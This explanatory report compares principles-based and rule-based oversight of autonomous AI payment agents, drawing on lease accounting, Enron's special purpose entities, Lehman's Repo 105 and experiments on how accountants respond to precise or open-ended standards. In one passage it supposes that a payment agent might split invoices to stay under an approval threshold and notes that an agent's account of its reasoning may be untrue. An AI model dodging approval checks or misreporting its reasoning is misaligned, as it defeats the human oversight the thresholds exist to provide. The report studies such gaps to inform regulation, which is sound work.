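# Principles or Detailed Rules for Overseeing Autonomous AI Agents: Evidence from Financial and Accounting Regulation

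## What the choice between principles and detailed rules involves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as paying, trading or changing files, without a person directing each step. An oversight requirement is a legal or supervisory duty to monitor, limit, correct or answer for what an agent does. Whoever writes one must decide how much to specify in advance and how much to leave to later judgement. Regulators of accounting, banking, consumer finance and automated trading have made this decision many times, sometimes favouring detailed rules and sometimes principles. Their record is the main evidence available to lawmakers who now face the same decision for AI agents.

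The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from the forum that joins Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, distinguishes AI agents from AI assistants by whether they act. An assistant may look something up and report back, while an agent breaks a goal into subtasks, plans their order and carries them out, for instance by making a payment. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point by separating two kinds of autonomy. The human keeps the choice of goal and hands over the choice of means.

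How far an agent acts alone depends on how people set it up. In the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a highly autonomous agent decides and executes by itself, while one with low autonomy pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes this setting from the agent's tools, which determine what it can do. An overseer can therefore restrict an agent in two ways, by removing tools and permissions or by requiring human approval, which means a person must agree before an agent's action takes effect.

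### One duty, written twice

Take a company that uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders, chooses when to pay and sends the instruction to the bank. The company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, as distinct from the developer that built its model. A lawmaker who wants the company to oversee this agent could write either of two sentences:

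- A person approves every payment above £10,000.
- The company keeps effective control of payments.

The £10,000 sentence is a detailed rule because its content is fixed before anyone acts. The effective-control sentence is a principle. It states an aim or a quality of conduct, and what it requires exactly is decided when somebody applies it. Regulators commonly want both. In the same paper, the DRCF calls for clear thresholds at which an agent must seek human approval and also says that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the organisation's responsibility for obeying the law.

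The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two forms only by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while an adjudicator decides the content of a standard (the legal economists' word for a principle) afterwards, when judging what someone has done. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. In a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) used water pollution as an example. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave the adjudicator to decide afterwards whether the released substance was hazardous.

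Kaplow treated the difference between rules and standards as one of degree and focused on the guidance people actually have, whatever the wording. If everyone expects the adjudicator to rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the standard works almost exactly as a rule would. Similarly, if a supervisor published a report that treated any unreviewed payment above £10,000 as a loss of control, the effective-control principle would work much like the £10,000 rule, even though its wording had not changed.

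Even the £10,000 rule needs interpretation, because "approves" can mean different things. An employee who clicks through two hundred payments in a minute has approved them in some sense. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people in this position stop exercising independent judgement and rubber-stamp whatever the AI suggests. Somebody will later have to decide whether clicking through counted as approval. Principles and detailed rules are therefore better seen as a spectrum than as two separate categories. A duty to approve payments that are "unusual for the company" would fall somewhere in the middle if it came with a list of signs: a new supplier, changed bank details, an amount far above the last invoice.

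Precision is separate from timing, though people often confuse the two. Kaplow uses "precision" to mean how finely a law distinguishes one sort of behaviour from another. The £10,000 rule settles its threshold in advance but is very imprecise, because it divides payments only at that amount. A £9,000 payment to an account opened yesterday goes through without a signature, while a £12,000 electricity bill needs one. A supervisor applying the effective-control principle could consider that the account is new and the bill familiar, but might not. Kaplow points out that the supposed subtlety of standards assumes adjudicators with virtually unlimited resources, and that tax codes and many safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce from an open question.

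Precision and complexity are also distinct. Precision is a main source of complexity because each extra distinction adds something to learn, but bad drafting can make a law confusing without making it more precise. A short rulebook also doesn't guarantee a simple or inexpensive regime, because a simple law can lead to complexity outside its text. Kaplow gives the example of taxation, where people devise complicated schemes to get around simple commands. A more elaborate tax law that stopped these schemes might leave everyone spending less in total.

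### Process, outcome and the conduct of supervisors

Requirements also differ in whether they govern what a company does or what results from it. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in an American study of safety regulation for high-hazard industries, calls these means and ends; this report calls them process duties and outcome duties. An order to install a particular type of valve is a process duty, while a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions is an outcome duty. The chapter also distinguishes commands aimed at one contributor to a problem from commands aimed at the whole problem, such as a duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards.

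Detailed rules often govern process and principles often govern outcomes, as in the two payment sentences, but this isn't always so. A lawmaker could set a detailed outcome duty, for example that no more than one payment in ten thousand may reach the wrong account, or an open process duty, for example that the company must run a programme for finding and correcting the agent's errors. The safety management programmes that the National Academies describe resemble the second example. The regulation usually lays down the basic elements of the programme, such as a risk analysis and a written plan, and leaves the firm to choose the technologies and working routines that will reduce the risk. Reed and colleagues found much the same approach in all four regimes they examined (online platforms, data protection, British financial services and the EU's AI Act). In each, the firm has to identify risks,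 put safeguards in place, watch for failures and improve the safeguards.

An outcome duty gives the firm more freedom, but its weakness is that it depends on measurement. In work discussed in The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese warns that regulators who set a required output should be able to monitor compliance. Otherwise a firm may meet the figure on paper while evading its purpose in ways no one is monitoring.

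The text of a requirement is in any case only half of the matter. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, distinguishes what a rulebook looks like from how regulation works in practice. She calls a regime formally principles-based if principles dominate its rulebook. She calls it substantively principles-based if supervisors behave in certain ways: they discuss the purpose of requirements with firms, adjust enforcement to a firm's attitude, look at outcomes and internal controls, and expect the firm to work out for itself much of what it should do. (Supervision here means a regulator's continuing examination of firms, as distinct from writing requirements or punishing breaches.)

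Either can exist without the other. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black 2008) describes how British Columbia's securities commission had a principles-based statute ready in 2004, which received royal assent but never came into force. The commission changed its supervision anyway and, in Black's account, delivered principles-based regulation without the new statute. Conversely, where enforcement is harsh and hard to predict, firms become so cautious that they reduce a set of principles to box-ticking. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator and the best-known advocate of principles, still had a handbook of several thousand pages in 2008. Anyone who cites a financial regime as evidence for principles or for detailed rules needs to establish which of Black's two senses the evidence concerns.

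### The five elements of a requirement

A working requirement includes more than the sentence that states the duty, though debates about principles and rules tend to focus on that sentence. The table divides a requirement into five elements and shows how much of each the two payment sentences supply.

| Element | What it settles | The £10,000 rule | The effective-control principle |
|---|---|---|---|
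| Scope | Which firms, products or systems the requirement covers | Payments above £10,000; no wording on which companies or agents | All payments; no wording on which companies or agents |
| Duty | What the company must do or achieve | Obtain a person's approval | Keep effective control |
| Test of compliance | How anyone decides whether the company met the duty | Whether approval came before each payment | A later judgement of whether control was effective |
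| Evidence owed | What the company must record and hand over | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
| Consequence of breach | What follows if the company fails | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

Both sentences are mostly blank, and a drafter can fill the blanks with specific requirements or with terms that call for judgement. A company might have an open duty to maintain effective control and a detailed duty to log every payment in a prescribed format. British data protection regulation already mixes the two to some extent. According to the DRCF, it requires traceable logs, which are easy to check for, and "meaningful" human involvement, which is harder to check.

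Scope is harder to settle than the table suggests. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most capable AI models, divides it into what the law covers, who must comply, where and from when. A poorly drawn scope can miss systems that carry significant risk or burden systems that do not. Current definitions of an agent differ enough to change which systems are covered. The DRCF counts any algorithmic system that takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions, whether or not it uses a language model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, includes only systems that can do most tasks independently and can plan over the long term towards a high-level goal. An older program that pays invoices on their due date could well count as an agent under the DRCF's definition but fall outside the Index.

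The consequence of breach can change how the rest of the regime works. Black argues that principles will not survive where a regulator punishes every minor infraction. Firms that face a penalty for each wrong guess will demand exact boundaries, and the regime will turn into a set of detailed requirements. If a legislature attached an automatic fine to the effective-control principle, it might within a few years have long guidance on what control means.

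Besides obeying requirements, firms adapt to them through regulatory arbitrage and creative compliance. Regulatory arbitrage exploits the scope of a requirement by changing the form, place or owner of an activity so that a lighter requirement applies while the risk stays much the same. For example, a company might move its payment agent to an affiliate in a country without an approval duty, where the agent goes on paying the same suppliers with the same money. Creative compliance exploits a requirement's duty or test by meeting the letter of the requirement while defeating its purpose, as when a company pays a £36,000 invoice in four instalments of £9,000 so that each falls below the threshold for approval.

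Black thinks qualitative duties, such as acting fairly or with integrity, are far harder to game than precise targets. She also points out that supervisors who have only detailed rules may strongly disapprove of the four instalments but have no basis for enforcement, because no rule has been broken. She therefore favours layers, with detailed rules under the principles in some areas and principles behind the rules to catch those who exploit the gaps.

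One way to build such layers is a safe harbour, a specified practice that the regulator accepts as compliance but does not require. The regulator of the payment agent might keep the effective-control principle and announce that a company meets it if a person approves every payment above £10,000 and checks the day's smaller payments each evening. A company with a better method could use that instead and argue that it also meets the principle. The Financial Services Authority came close to this when it "confirmed" guidance written by industry bodies. A firm that followed the guidance could rely on it for protection against enforcement, and the regulator would not hold a departure from it against the firm. As Black notes, however, confirmed guidance lacked the formal status of a safe harbour.

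### Why finance, and where the comparison weakens

Finance offers useful evidence because its regulators have worked under conditions that regulators of AI agents now share. Firms keep introducing products that the rule-writers had not foreseen. Black reports that the Financial Services Authority favored principles partly because they last longer in a rapidly changing market. Firms also know their products better than supervisors do, and they profit directly from finding ways around costly requirements. Finance also provides examples of both principles and detailed rules failing. Black wrote after the 2008 crisis that the reputation of principles-based regulation had been severely damaged and that detailed rules had not fared much better.

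The two fields have also begun to overlap. In October 2026 the British regulators issued a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which now supervises how British financial firms behave, followed in November with its own guidance. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that not only give information but also move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

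One of the two limits to the comparison is that agents act on their own. Financial regulation depends on people being able to foresee and control the risks of their work, and Britain makes named senior managers answerable for doing so. Reed and colleagues doubt that this assumption will hold for agents. A regulator might treat an agent as a kind of employee, since companies have always answered for their employees, but they consider agents less predictable. An agent can mistake correlation for cause, its tolerance for risk may differ from the company's, and its account of its own reasoning may be untrue. The developer also holds much of the relevant knowledge. Reed and colleagues argue from how language models reach decisions and do not compare agents' errors with those of staff, so their argument does not establish how large the difference is in any particular job. The difference still matters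 for creative compliance. In a bank, someone has to think of splitting the invoice and want to do it, but an agent told to pay suppliers promptly might split it because approval causes delay, without anyone at the company intending or noticing it.

The other limit is how quickly agents and their uses change. A loan contract keeps its terms until somebody redrafts it, but an agent's behaviour can change when the developer updates the model or the company connects a new tool. Reed and colleagues also cite work on a further kind of drift that builds up as the agent interacts with its surroundings. Even automated trading, the nearest financial precedent, mostly involved narrower software. *How are AI agents used?* describes agents as able to create and execute trading strategies more adaptively than traditional trade-execution programs. Companies' use of agents is also changing quickly. In March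 2026 the DRCF described most agents in use as needing close supervision and handling only a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. By late November, according to Albu's report, the FCA saw firms across financial services moving from experiments to deployment. A £10,000 approval threshold may suit an agent that handles one claim at a time, but an agent that sends two thousand payments of £5,000 in an afternoon can spend £10 million without needing approval for any of them.

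## How companies built transactions around numerical accounting tests

For decades, large American companies did in their accounts what an employee does on a small scale by splitting an invoice to stay below an approval threshold. A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given day. Lenders, investors and rating agencies use it to judge leverage, which is roughly how much a company owns or owes for each dollar of shareholders' money (equity). High leverage makes borrowing more expensive, so a company gains from any arrangement that brings in money or equipment without adding a visible debt. Banks have a further reason to use such arrangements, because their capital requirements depend on similar figures. Accounting standards determine which arrangements count as debts, and for leases, Enron's partnerships and Lehman Brothers' short-term borrowing, the answer depended in large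 part on a number.

### Leases and the 90% line

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting standards, wanted companies to report a lease as a debt when it amounted to buying the asset on credit. FASB's *Accounting for Leases* (1976), usually called FAS 13, turned that aim into four tests, which the software company insightsoftware's *Capital Lease* sets out. A company had to put a lease on its balance sheet if any one of these was true:

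- The lease transferred ownership to the company by the end of its term.
- It gave the company an option to buy the asset at a bargain price.
- Its term covered 75% or more of the asset's estimated economic life.
- The payments, discounted to their value today, came to 90% or more of the asset's value.

A lease that met none of the tests was an "operating lease". The company reported the rent as an expense each year and listed its future payments in the notes to the accounts, but it recorded no debt for the lease on its balance sheet.

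Suppose a company needs a machine worth $1,000,000 that will last eight years, and leases it for five with no option to buy. Five years is 62.5% of the machine's life, so only the 90% test matters, and the line falls at $900,000. With an interest rate of 8% and equal payments at the end of each year, the calculation is:

Value today = annual payment × (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) ÷ 0.08 = annual payment × 3.9927

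| | Cheaper lease | Dearer lease |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payment | about $225,160 | about $225,660 |
| Value of the payments today | $899,000 | $901,000 |
| Share of the machine's value | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Debt on the balance sheet | none | $901,000 |

A difference of about $500 a year in rent determines whether $901,000 of debt appears on the company's balance sheet. If the company already has $1 million of debt and $1 million of equity, its reported debt stays equal to its equity under the cheaper lease but rises to 1.9 times equity under the more expensive one. A company negotiating the more expensive lease would therefore have a strong reason to ask for a slightly lower rent, or to move some of the cost into charges that the test excludes.

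A company might not even need to change the rent. The 90% test depends on an interest rate, normally the company's own estimate of what it would pay to borrow. At 8.1% instead of 8%, the more expensive lease's payments are worth about $898,600 today, and the debt disappears from its balance sheet. The 75% test depends on an estimate of how long the asset will last. A six-year lease meets it if the machine lasts eight years but not if it lasts nine. If nobody could objectively determine the value of the space leased by a shop or office tenant, FASB let the tenant skip the 90% test and apply only the test of useful life. *Is Lessee Accounting Working?* reports that tenants uniformly asserted that they could never practically estimate the value of part of a building, and then used subjective estimates to get around the remaining test.

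Keeping leases off the balance sheet could make a company's reported debt much lower. The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the international counterpart of FASB, summarises a 1991 study by Imhoff and colleagues of seven American firms that used operating leases heavily and seven similar firms that used them little. Putting the leases on the balance sheet raised the ratio of debt to equity by 191% in the first group and by 47% in the second. The study covered only fourteen firms, chosen for contrast, so it can't establish what was typical.

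Congress ordered a wider study after Enron collapsed, and the SEC (2005), the American securities regulator, published its staff's report that June. The magazine CFO reported the staff's estimate that the standards let listed companies keep $1.25 trillion of future lease payments off their balance sheets. That sum isn't discounted, so it overstates the debt that would have appeared. The cheaper lease above would add about $1,126,000 to it. According to projectfinance.law's interview with a Deloitte accountant, *SEC takes aim at lease accounting*, one of the staff's goals for financial reporting was to discourage companies from structuring transactions for their accounting effect.

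Weak auditing can't explain much of this, because an auditor who checked the cheaper lease would have found that it complied. FASB wanted to catch leases that passed on substantially all the risks and benefits of ownership, but an auditor had little basis for invoking that purpose against a lease that met none of the four tests. Most of the fault therefore lies with how much depended on the threshold. Crossing from 89.9% to 90.1% changed the reported debt from nothing to the whole amount. Vaguer wording would have made the threshold harder to target, a question that experiments on accountants have since addressed, but companies would have gained just as much by staying below it.

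The reform made the line matter less. From 2019, the international standard IFRS 16 and its American counterpart ASC 842 (which applied to listed companies first) required lessees to put nearly all leases longer than twelve months on the balance sheet. Both leases in the example would now appear as debts of roughly $900,000. IFRS 16 also exempts low-value items, such as laptops, and largely ends the distinction between types of lease for lessees. ASC 842 keeps the distinction, but it mainly affects how lessees spread the expense over the years.

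The American wording also became more open-ended. ELFA, the trade association of American equipment lessors, described a draft that tested whether a lease covered a "major part" of the asset's life and whether the payments equalled "substantially all" of its value. The final standard uses both phrases, and its guidance gives 75% and 90% as a reasonable way to apply them. The old numbers survive as something close to a safe harbour, much as Kaplow's account would predict, but they do less harm because much less depends on them. Companies also have some reason to keep leases within a new twelve-month threshold, though they must count any renewal period that they are reasonably certain to use.

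The change took a long time. FASB responded to the SEC staff's report in February 2006, according to IAS Plus' *FASB response to SEC on off-balance-sheet items* (2006). When the standard-setters still hoped to publish a revised draft by the end of 2012, ELFA expected companies to switch in about 2017. Companies switched in 2019, 43 years after FAS 13.

### Enron and the 3% outside owner

Leases at least appeared in the notes to a company's accounts, but Enron, a Texas energy company, used special purpose entities, which could hide an entire business and its debts. A special purpose entity is a company or partnership set up for a narrow task, such as holding a group of assets, and it can borrow in its own name. If Enron controlled one, it normally had to consolidate it, which meant adding the entity's assets and debts to its own balance sheet.

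*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) describes the test that let a company keep a special purpose entity off its balance sheet. An owner independent of the company had to invest equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets, keep that money at risk throughout, and control the entity. For an entity with $100 million of assets, $3 million from an outside owner could be enough, and the other $97 million could be borrowed. The company could then record gains and losses on its dealings with the entity as if the entity were an unrelated party.

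The most damaging use of the test began with JEDI, a $500 million joint venture between Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. The two partners shared control, so Enron did not have to consolidate JEDI or show its debt. In November 1997 Enron wanted to buy out CalPERS so that the fund would invest in a larger partnership. Unless a new partner replaced CalPERS, Enron would have to add JEDI's debts to its balance sheet.

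Enron therefore helped one of its own finance employees, Michael Kopper, set up an entity called Chewco, which bought CalPERS's share. To keep Chewco and JEDI off its balance sheet, Enron needed an outside investor to provide the 3%. It could not find one, so it financed the purchase almost entirely with debt, but it still left both entities out of its accounts. Kopper had invested $125,000 of his own money, and he and a friend received more than $10 million when Enron bought Chewco out in March 2001.

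In October 2001 Enron announced a $544 million charge against its earnings and a $1.2 billion reduction in its equity, both connected with LJM2, a partnership that its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had created and managed. Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had meanwhile looked closely at Chewco and concluded that it had never met the test. They reached the same conclusion about an entity that Fastow's earlier partnership, LJM1, had funded. In November Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997, and less than a month later it filed for bankruptcy. The corrections for Chewco and LJM1 were as follows:

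| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million (27%) | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million (19%) | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $248 million (28%) | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $99 million (10%) | $628 million |

The Chewco figures are mainly evidence about checking and conflicts of interest, rather than about the harm done by a precise rule. Enron broke the rule, and a principle that Andersen applied as badly would probably have worked no better. An auditor who had asked in 1997 who the outside investor was, and how much of the investor's money was at risk, should have refused the treatment. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether the mistake came from carelessness, bad judgement or people putting their own interests first, because Kopper and Andersen declined to speak to them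 about it. They found that Andersen had advised extensively on structuring almost all the transactions they examined, and had billed $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and LJM deals on top of its regular audit fees. The committee could not compel evidence from outsiders, and one of its three members had sat on Enron's board during the period, so its allocation of blame among individuals is less reliable than its figures.

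The 3% test deserves criticism because it would have let Enron lawfully keep the same debts off its balance sheet if the company had found a genuine outsider with the required money and control. Lenders would still have provided 97% of the funds. The identity of an investor who supplies only 3% is a poor guide to who will lose money if the assets fall in value.

A hedge normally passes the risk of a loss to someone else for a fee. In 2000 and 2001 Enron bought "hedges" against falls in its investments from entities called the Raptors. LJM2 supplied the outside equity that was supposed to keep the Raptors off Enron's balance sheet, but most of what they had to pay Enron with was Enron's own stock. When the investments and the stock fell together, the Raptors could not pay. Until then, they let Enron report gains that offset its losses, and in the last two quarters of 2000 they accounted for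 $532 million of its $650 million in pre-tax earnings. Powers and colleagues judged that many of the most significant deals had no real economic aim and apparently existed to produce favourable accounts. In this part of the case, the lack of an economic purpose caused more of the harm, though Andersen had approved the transactions.

FASB replaced the 3% test in 2003 with an interpretation known as FIN 46, which presumed that outside equity below 10% of an entity's assets was too little unless the company could demonstrate otherwise. More importantly, if an entity's equity was too thin to support it, FIN 46 required the party that would bear most of its expected losses to consolidate it or, if there was no such party, the one that would receive most of its expected gains. A company whose guarantees left it with most of the likely losses could no longer avoid consolidation just because an outsider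 held a 3% or even a 5% stake.

"Most of the expected losses" is also a numerical threshold, set at 50%, and it depends on a forecast. In 2009 FASB replaced the calculation with a judgement about which party has both the power to direct the entity's most important activities and a potentially significant share of its losses or benefits. Over six years, the test changed from a simple number to a complicated one and then to something much closer to a principle.

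### Lehman's quarter-end sales

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, applied an accounting standard that already called for judgement. Like other investment banks, it financed itself through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later for the same amount plus interest. This is a loan with the securities as collateral, and banks normally report it as one. Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, reconstructed for the bankruptcy court how Lehman reported some of its repos as sales.

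SFAS 140 allowed a company to book a transfer as a sale only if it had given up control of the assets. The assets had to be beyond the reach of the company's creditors, the recipient had to be free to pledge or exchange them, and the company could not keep effective control through an agreement to buy them back. A repo could meet the last condition despite including a repurchase agreement, because FASB reasoned that a right to repurchase is secure only if the company holds enough cash to cover "substantially all" of the cost of replacing the securities if the other side fails to return them. FASB said that this phrase required judgement. As an example, it said that arrangements in which the cash came to as much as 98% of the securities' value typically fell clearly within the guideline, and that others typically fell well outside it.

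Lehman built its transaction on that example. In an ordinary repo of this kind, it handed over about $102 of securities for $100 of cash. In a Repo 105, it handed over at least $105, so the cash was about 95% of the securities' value. (Repo 108, a version for shares, normally used $108, and the totals below include it.) The other side usually hadn't asked for the extra collateral. Lehman offered it so that it could argue that it could no longer afford to replace the securities, and had therefore lost control of them and sold them.

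Lehman also needed a lawyer's opinion that the transfer was legally a sale. It could not find an American firm that would provide one, so it relied on an opinion under English law from the London firm Linklaters. Lehman's American businesses passed their securities to its London subsidiary, which carried out the transactions. Lehman thus used regulatory arbitrage between countries to complete its creative compliance.

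The balance sheet changed in two steps, which Valukas illustrates with simplified figures. Take a bank with $800 billion of assets and $27 billion of equity. Net leverage, the ratio that Lehman publicised, left out some assets, here $350 billion of them:

Before: (800 − 350) ÷ 27 = 16.7

The bank now raises $50 billion through Repo 105. Securities leave the balance sheet and cash replaces them, so total assets stay the same, and the bank records no debt because it has supposedly made a sale. It then uses the cash to repay $50 billion of other debts:

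After: (750 − 350) ÷ 27 = 14.8

With an ordinary repo the securities would have stayed on the balance sheet and the new loan would have replaced the old debts, leaving the ratio at 16.7. The bank in the example owes as much as before. A few days into the new quarter Lehman would borrow again, repay the cash and take the securities back. Its actual figures at the ends of three successive quarters were:

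| Quarter ending | Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.38 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

In its papers, Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, treated a change of 0.1 in this ratio as big enough to justify reopening a closed balance sheet. Repo 105 moved the ratio by 1.7 to 1.9. One former director, Henry Kaufman, told Valukas that even $50 billion and a change of about two points would not have been significant to him. But the rating agencies, government regulators and other directors told Valukas they would have wanted to know about Repo 105.

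The evidence of Lehman's purpose is unusually clear. Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo, and Lehman could have raised the same cash from substantially the same lenders with the same securities. Its former financial controller said the transactions had "no substance". An executive who became its president in June 2008 called them "another drug we r on" in an email that April. Managers had set internal limits, including a cap of $25 billion at the end of each quarter, but they didn't enforce the cap, and Lehman's use reached about twice that amount in each of the first two quarters of 2008.

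Ernst & Young knew about the policy. Its lead partner told Valukas that the firm had reviewed Lehman's reading of SFAS 140 in theory, but had not tested whether actual transactions complied or considered their number and timing. In June 2008 a senior Lehman employee, Matthew Lee, told the auditors that Lehman had moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter. Notes from the interview record this, although the lead partner did not remember it. The auditors met the board's audit committee the next day and did not mention the allegation. Four weeks later they signed their review of the quarter's accounts. Supervisors of AI agents could make the same mistake by approving a company's written policy on payments without checking what its agents pay, in total and over time.

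Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 met SFAS 140, because he thought the answer made no difference to the claims he was examining. Lehman had told investors that it treated repos as loans and had never disclosed the exceptions. American courts had already held that accounts can mislead even when each entry follows the rules, since the accounts as a whole must present the company's position fairly. He concluded that there was enough evidence to support claims against four senior officers and Ernst & Young, which is not a finding that they were liable.

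The detailed standard thus had a principle behind it, as Black recommends, and that principle gave Valukas a basis for criticism that did not depend on the 98% figure. But it did not stop the practice while Lehman was in business, because the people who could have applied it either didn't know about the transactions or knew and did nothing. The 98% example gave Lehman a target, but secrecy and weak auditing did more damage. If the notes to the accounts had disclosed $50 billion of temporary sales, readers could have added the amount back, and Lehman would have had much less reason to pay extra for Repo 105.

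In 2011 FASB removed the amount of collateral from the test of effective control. A bank that agrees to buy back the same securities before they mature now generally has to report a loan, regardless of how much extra collateral it provides. Lehman began using Repo 105 in 2001, within about a year of the standard it relied on.

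## What experiments and company data show about precise and open-ended accounting standards

The lease tests, Enron's partnerships and Repo 105 are well known because they went badly, and they don't show what the same companies would have done under differently worded standards. Accounting researchers have studied the effect of wording by giving accountants the same transaction under either a precise or an open-ended standard, and by comparing the accounts of companies that report under different standards. Most of this work concerns earnings management, which means choosing transactions or accounting treatments to move reported profit towards a figure managers want.

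### How wording changes the method of avoidance

For *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms to describe occasions when they believed a client was trying to manage its earnings. The auditors recalled 515 attempts. Managers were more likely to structure a transaction to get the accounting result they wanted when the standard was precise, for example by pricing a lease at 89.9% of a machine's value. When the standard was imprecise, they were more likely to bias a judgement about the transaction without changing the transaction itself, for example by underestimating how many customers would fail to pay.

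Auditors were also less likely to demand a correction in these two situations, because a lease at 89.9% complies with the rule. Similarly, an auditor who thinks an estimate is too optimistic has trouble proving it wrong if the standard permits a range. Precision therefore affected how managers tried to manage earnings, but neither precise nor open-ended standards put the auditor in a strong position. The survey covers one firm, relies on memory, and omits attempts the auditors didn't notice.

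In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked experienced preparers of company accounts to classify the same lease, which could reasonably have been kept on or off the balance sheet. One group used the American test, whether the lease covered at least 75% of the asset's life, and the other used the international wording of the time, whether it was "for the major part" of that life. Of the 49 professionals given the 75% test, 61% kept the lease off the balance sheet, compared with 15% of the 47 given the open wording. The researchers also varied the strength of the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditor, but wording made a large difference across the whole sample.

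They traced this difference to two causes. People with the open wording worried more that a regulator would second-guess them, and they thought more about the economic substance of the lease. An accountant can defend a decision by pointing to a precise threshold, but one who has had to decide what "major part" means must be able to justify that interpretation.

Similar experiments support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In one by Psaros and Trotman (2004), described by Hunter, Rose and colleagues in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, marginally more people chose not to consolidate another entity's accounts under a rules-based standard. In another, Peytcheva (2018) showed people a drawing that resembles both a duck and a rabbit, and paid them in a way that favoured "rabbit". Fewer people gave the profitable answer under principles than under rules when the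 picture was ambiguous, but the type of guideline made no difference when it was fairly clear. Open-ended wording seems to matter mainly in close cases, which are also the cases that companies have most reason to create.

Part of the effect may come from people reading the open wording as a stricter threshold. When Hunter and colleagues asked what minimum percentage "the major part" meant, participants who had worked with that wording answered 62.6% on average, well below the American 75%. A five-year lease on a machine that lasts eight years covers 62.5% of its life, which is well below the 75% threshold but almost exactly at that average. A lawmaker who replaces a number with a phrase may therefore make the requirement stricter as well as vaguer, and a comparison of the two wordings can mix up these effects. Hunter and colleagues reran their analysis on people who put the phrase at between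 70% and 80%, and found a similar but weaker pattern, with only 26 of the 67 participants in the open-wording group left.

### When pay reverses the result

Hunter and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to test whether the advantage of open wording depends on how a company pays its managers. They recruited 135 senior finance staff, 59 in the United States and 76 in Bangladesh, with an average of 18 years of experience. Each participant played the controller of a company just short of its profit forecast and had to classify a seven-year lease with an option for an eighth year. Classifying it as an operating lease would let the company meet the forecast. Some participants read that managers received stock they could sell at any time, while others read that managers had to hold it for at least five years.

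Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely an operating lease) to 10 (definitely a capital lease, which goes on the balance sheet). With the open wording, the average fell from 6.9 when managers could sell at once to 5.1 when they had to wait. With the 75% test, it rose by 0.8 points, which is small enough to be chance. The difference between these two changes was statistically significant (p = 0.026). Open wording produced more cautious accounts under short-term pay, as in the earlier experiment, but more aggressive ones under long-term pay.

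Hunter and colleagues argue that long-term pay shifts people's attention from this year's profit, which regulators watch closely, to keeping long-term debts off the balance sheet, and that people then use the freedom in the open wording to do so. The result is awkward for reformers because holding periods for stock are a common remedy for short-sighted management, but it comes from a single experiment with about 34 people in each of its four groups. Concern about economic substance explained part of the change, but fear of second-guessing by regulators did not, contrary to what Agoglia and colleagues had found.

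### Who applies the wording

A company's accountants decide how to report a transaction, and its auditor can challenge that decision. In *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, Jamal and Tan (2010) varied both the standard and the type of auditor. Experienced financial managers who had a reason to keep a lease off the balance sheet learned that their auditor was principles-oriented, rules-oriented, or inclined to side with the client. The type of auditor made no difference to how they reported the lease under the rules-based standard. Under the principles-based standard, they were least likely to keep it off the balance sheet when the auditor was principles-oriented.

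The effect of a standard's wording therefore depends on the auditor. A precise rule limits what even a determined auditor can object to, while a principle gives that auditor grounds to object but also gives a compliant auditor a reason to accept the company's accounting. Jamal and Tan concluded that a move toward principles-based standards would probably improve reporting only if auditors also changed how they thought.

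Backof, Bamber and Carpenter (2016), in *Do auditor judgment frameworks help in constraining aggressive reporting*, tested one way to encourage that change. They gave managers and partners at the four largest accounting firms a framework that made them weigh the advantages and drawbacks of alternative accounting treatments, which helped them resist aggressive reporting. A procedure for making judgements can therefore support an open-ended standard without prescribing the answer.

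Auditors may also follow industry norms to protect themselves. Boyle (2024), in *How do auditors' use of industry norms differentially impact management evaluations*, asked 191 managers to assess an auditor who justified a proposed correction either by professional judgement or by the usual practice in the industry. Under a less precise standard, an appeal to industry practice made the managers think better of the audit, whereas under a more precise one they judged the auditor by the facts of the transaction. Managers help to choose and retain auditors, so this gives auditors a reason to follow industry practice. Jurors' verdicts give them another. Boyle cites an experiment by Kadous and Mercer (2012) in which jurors found against auditors less often if a decision under an imprecise standard matched an industry norm.

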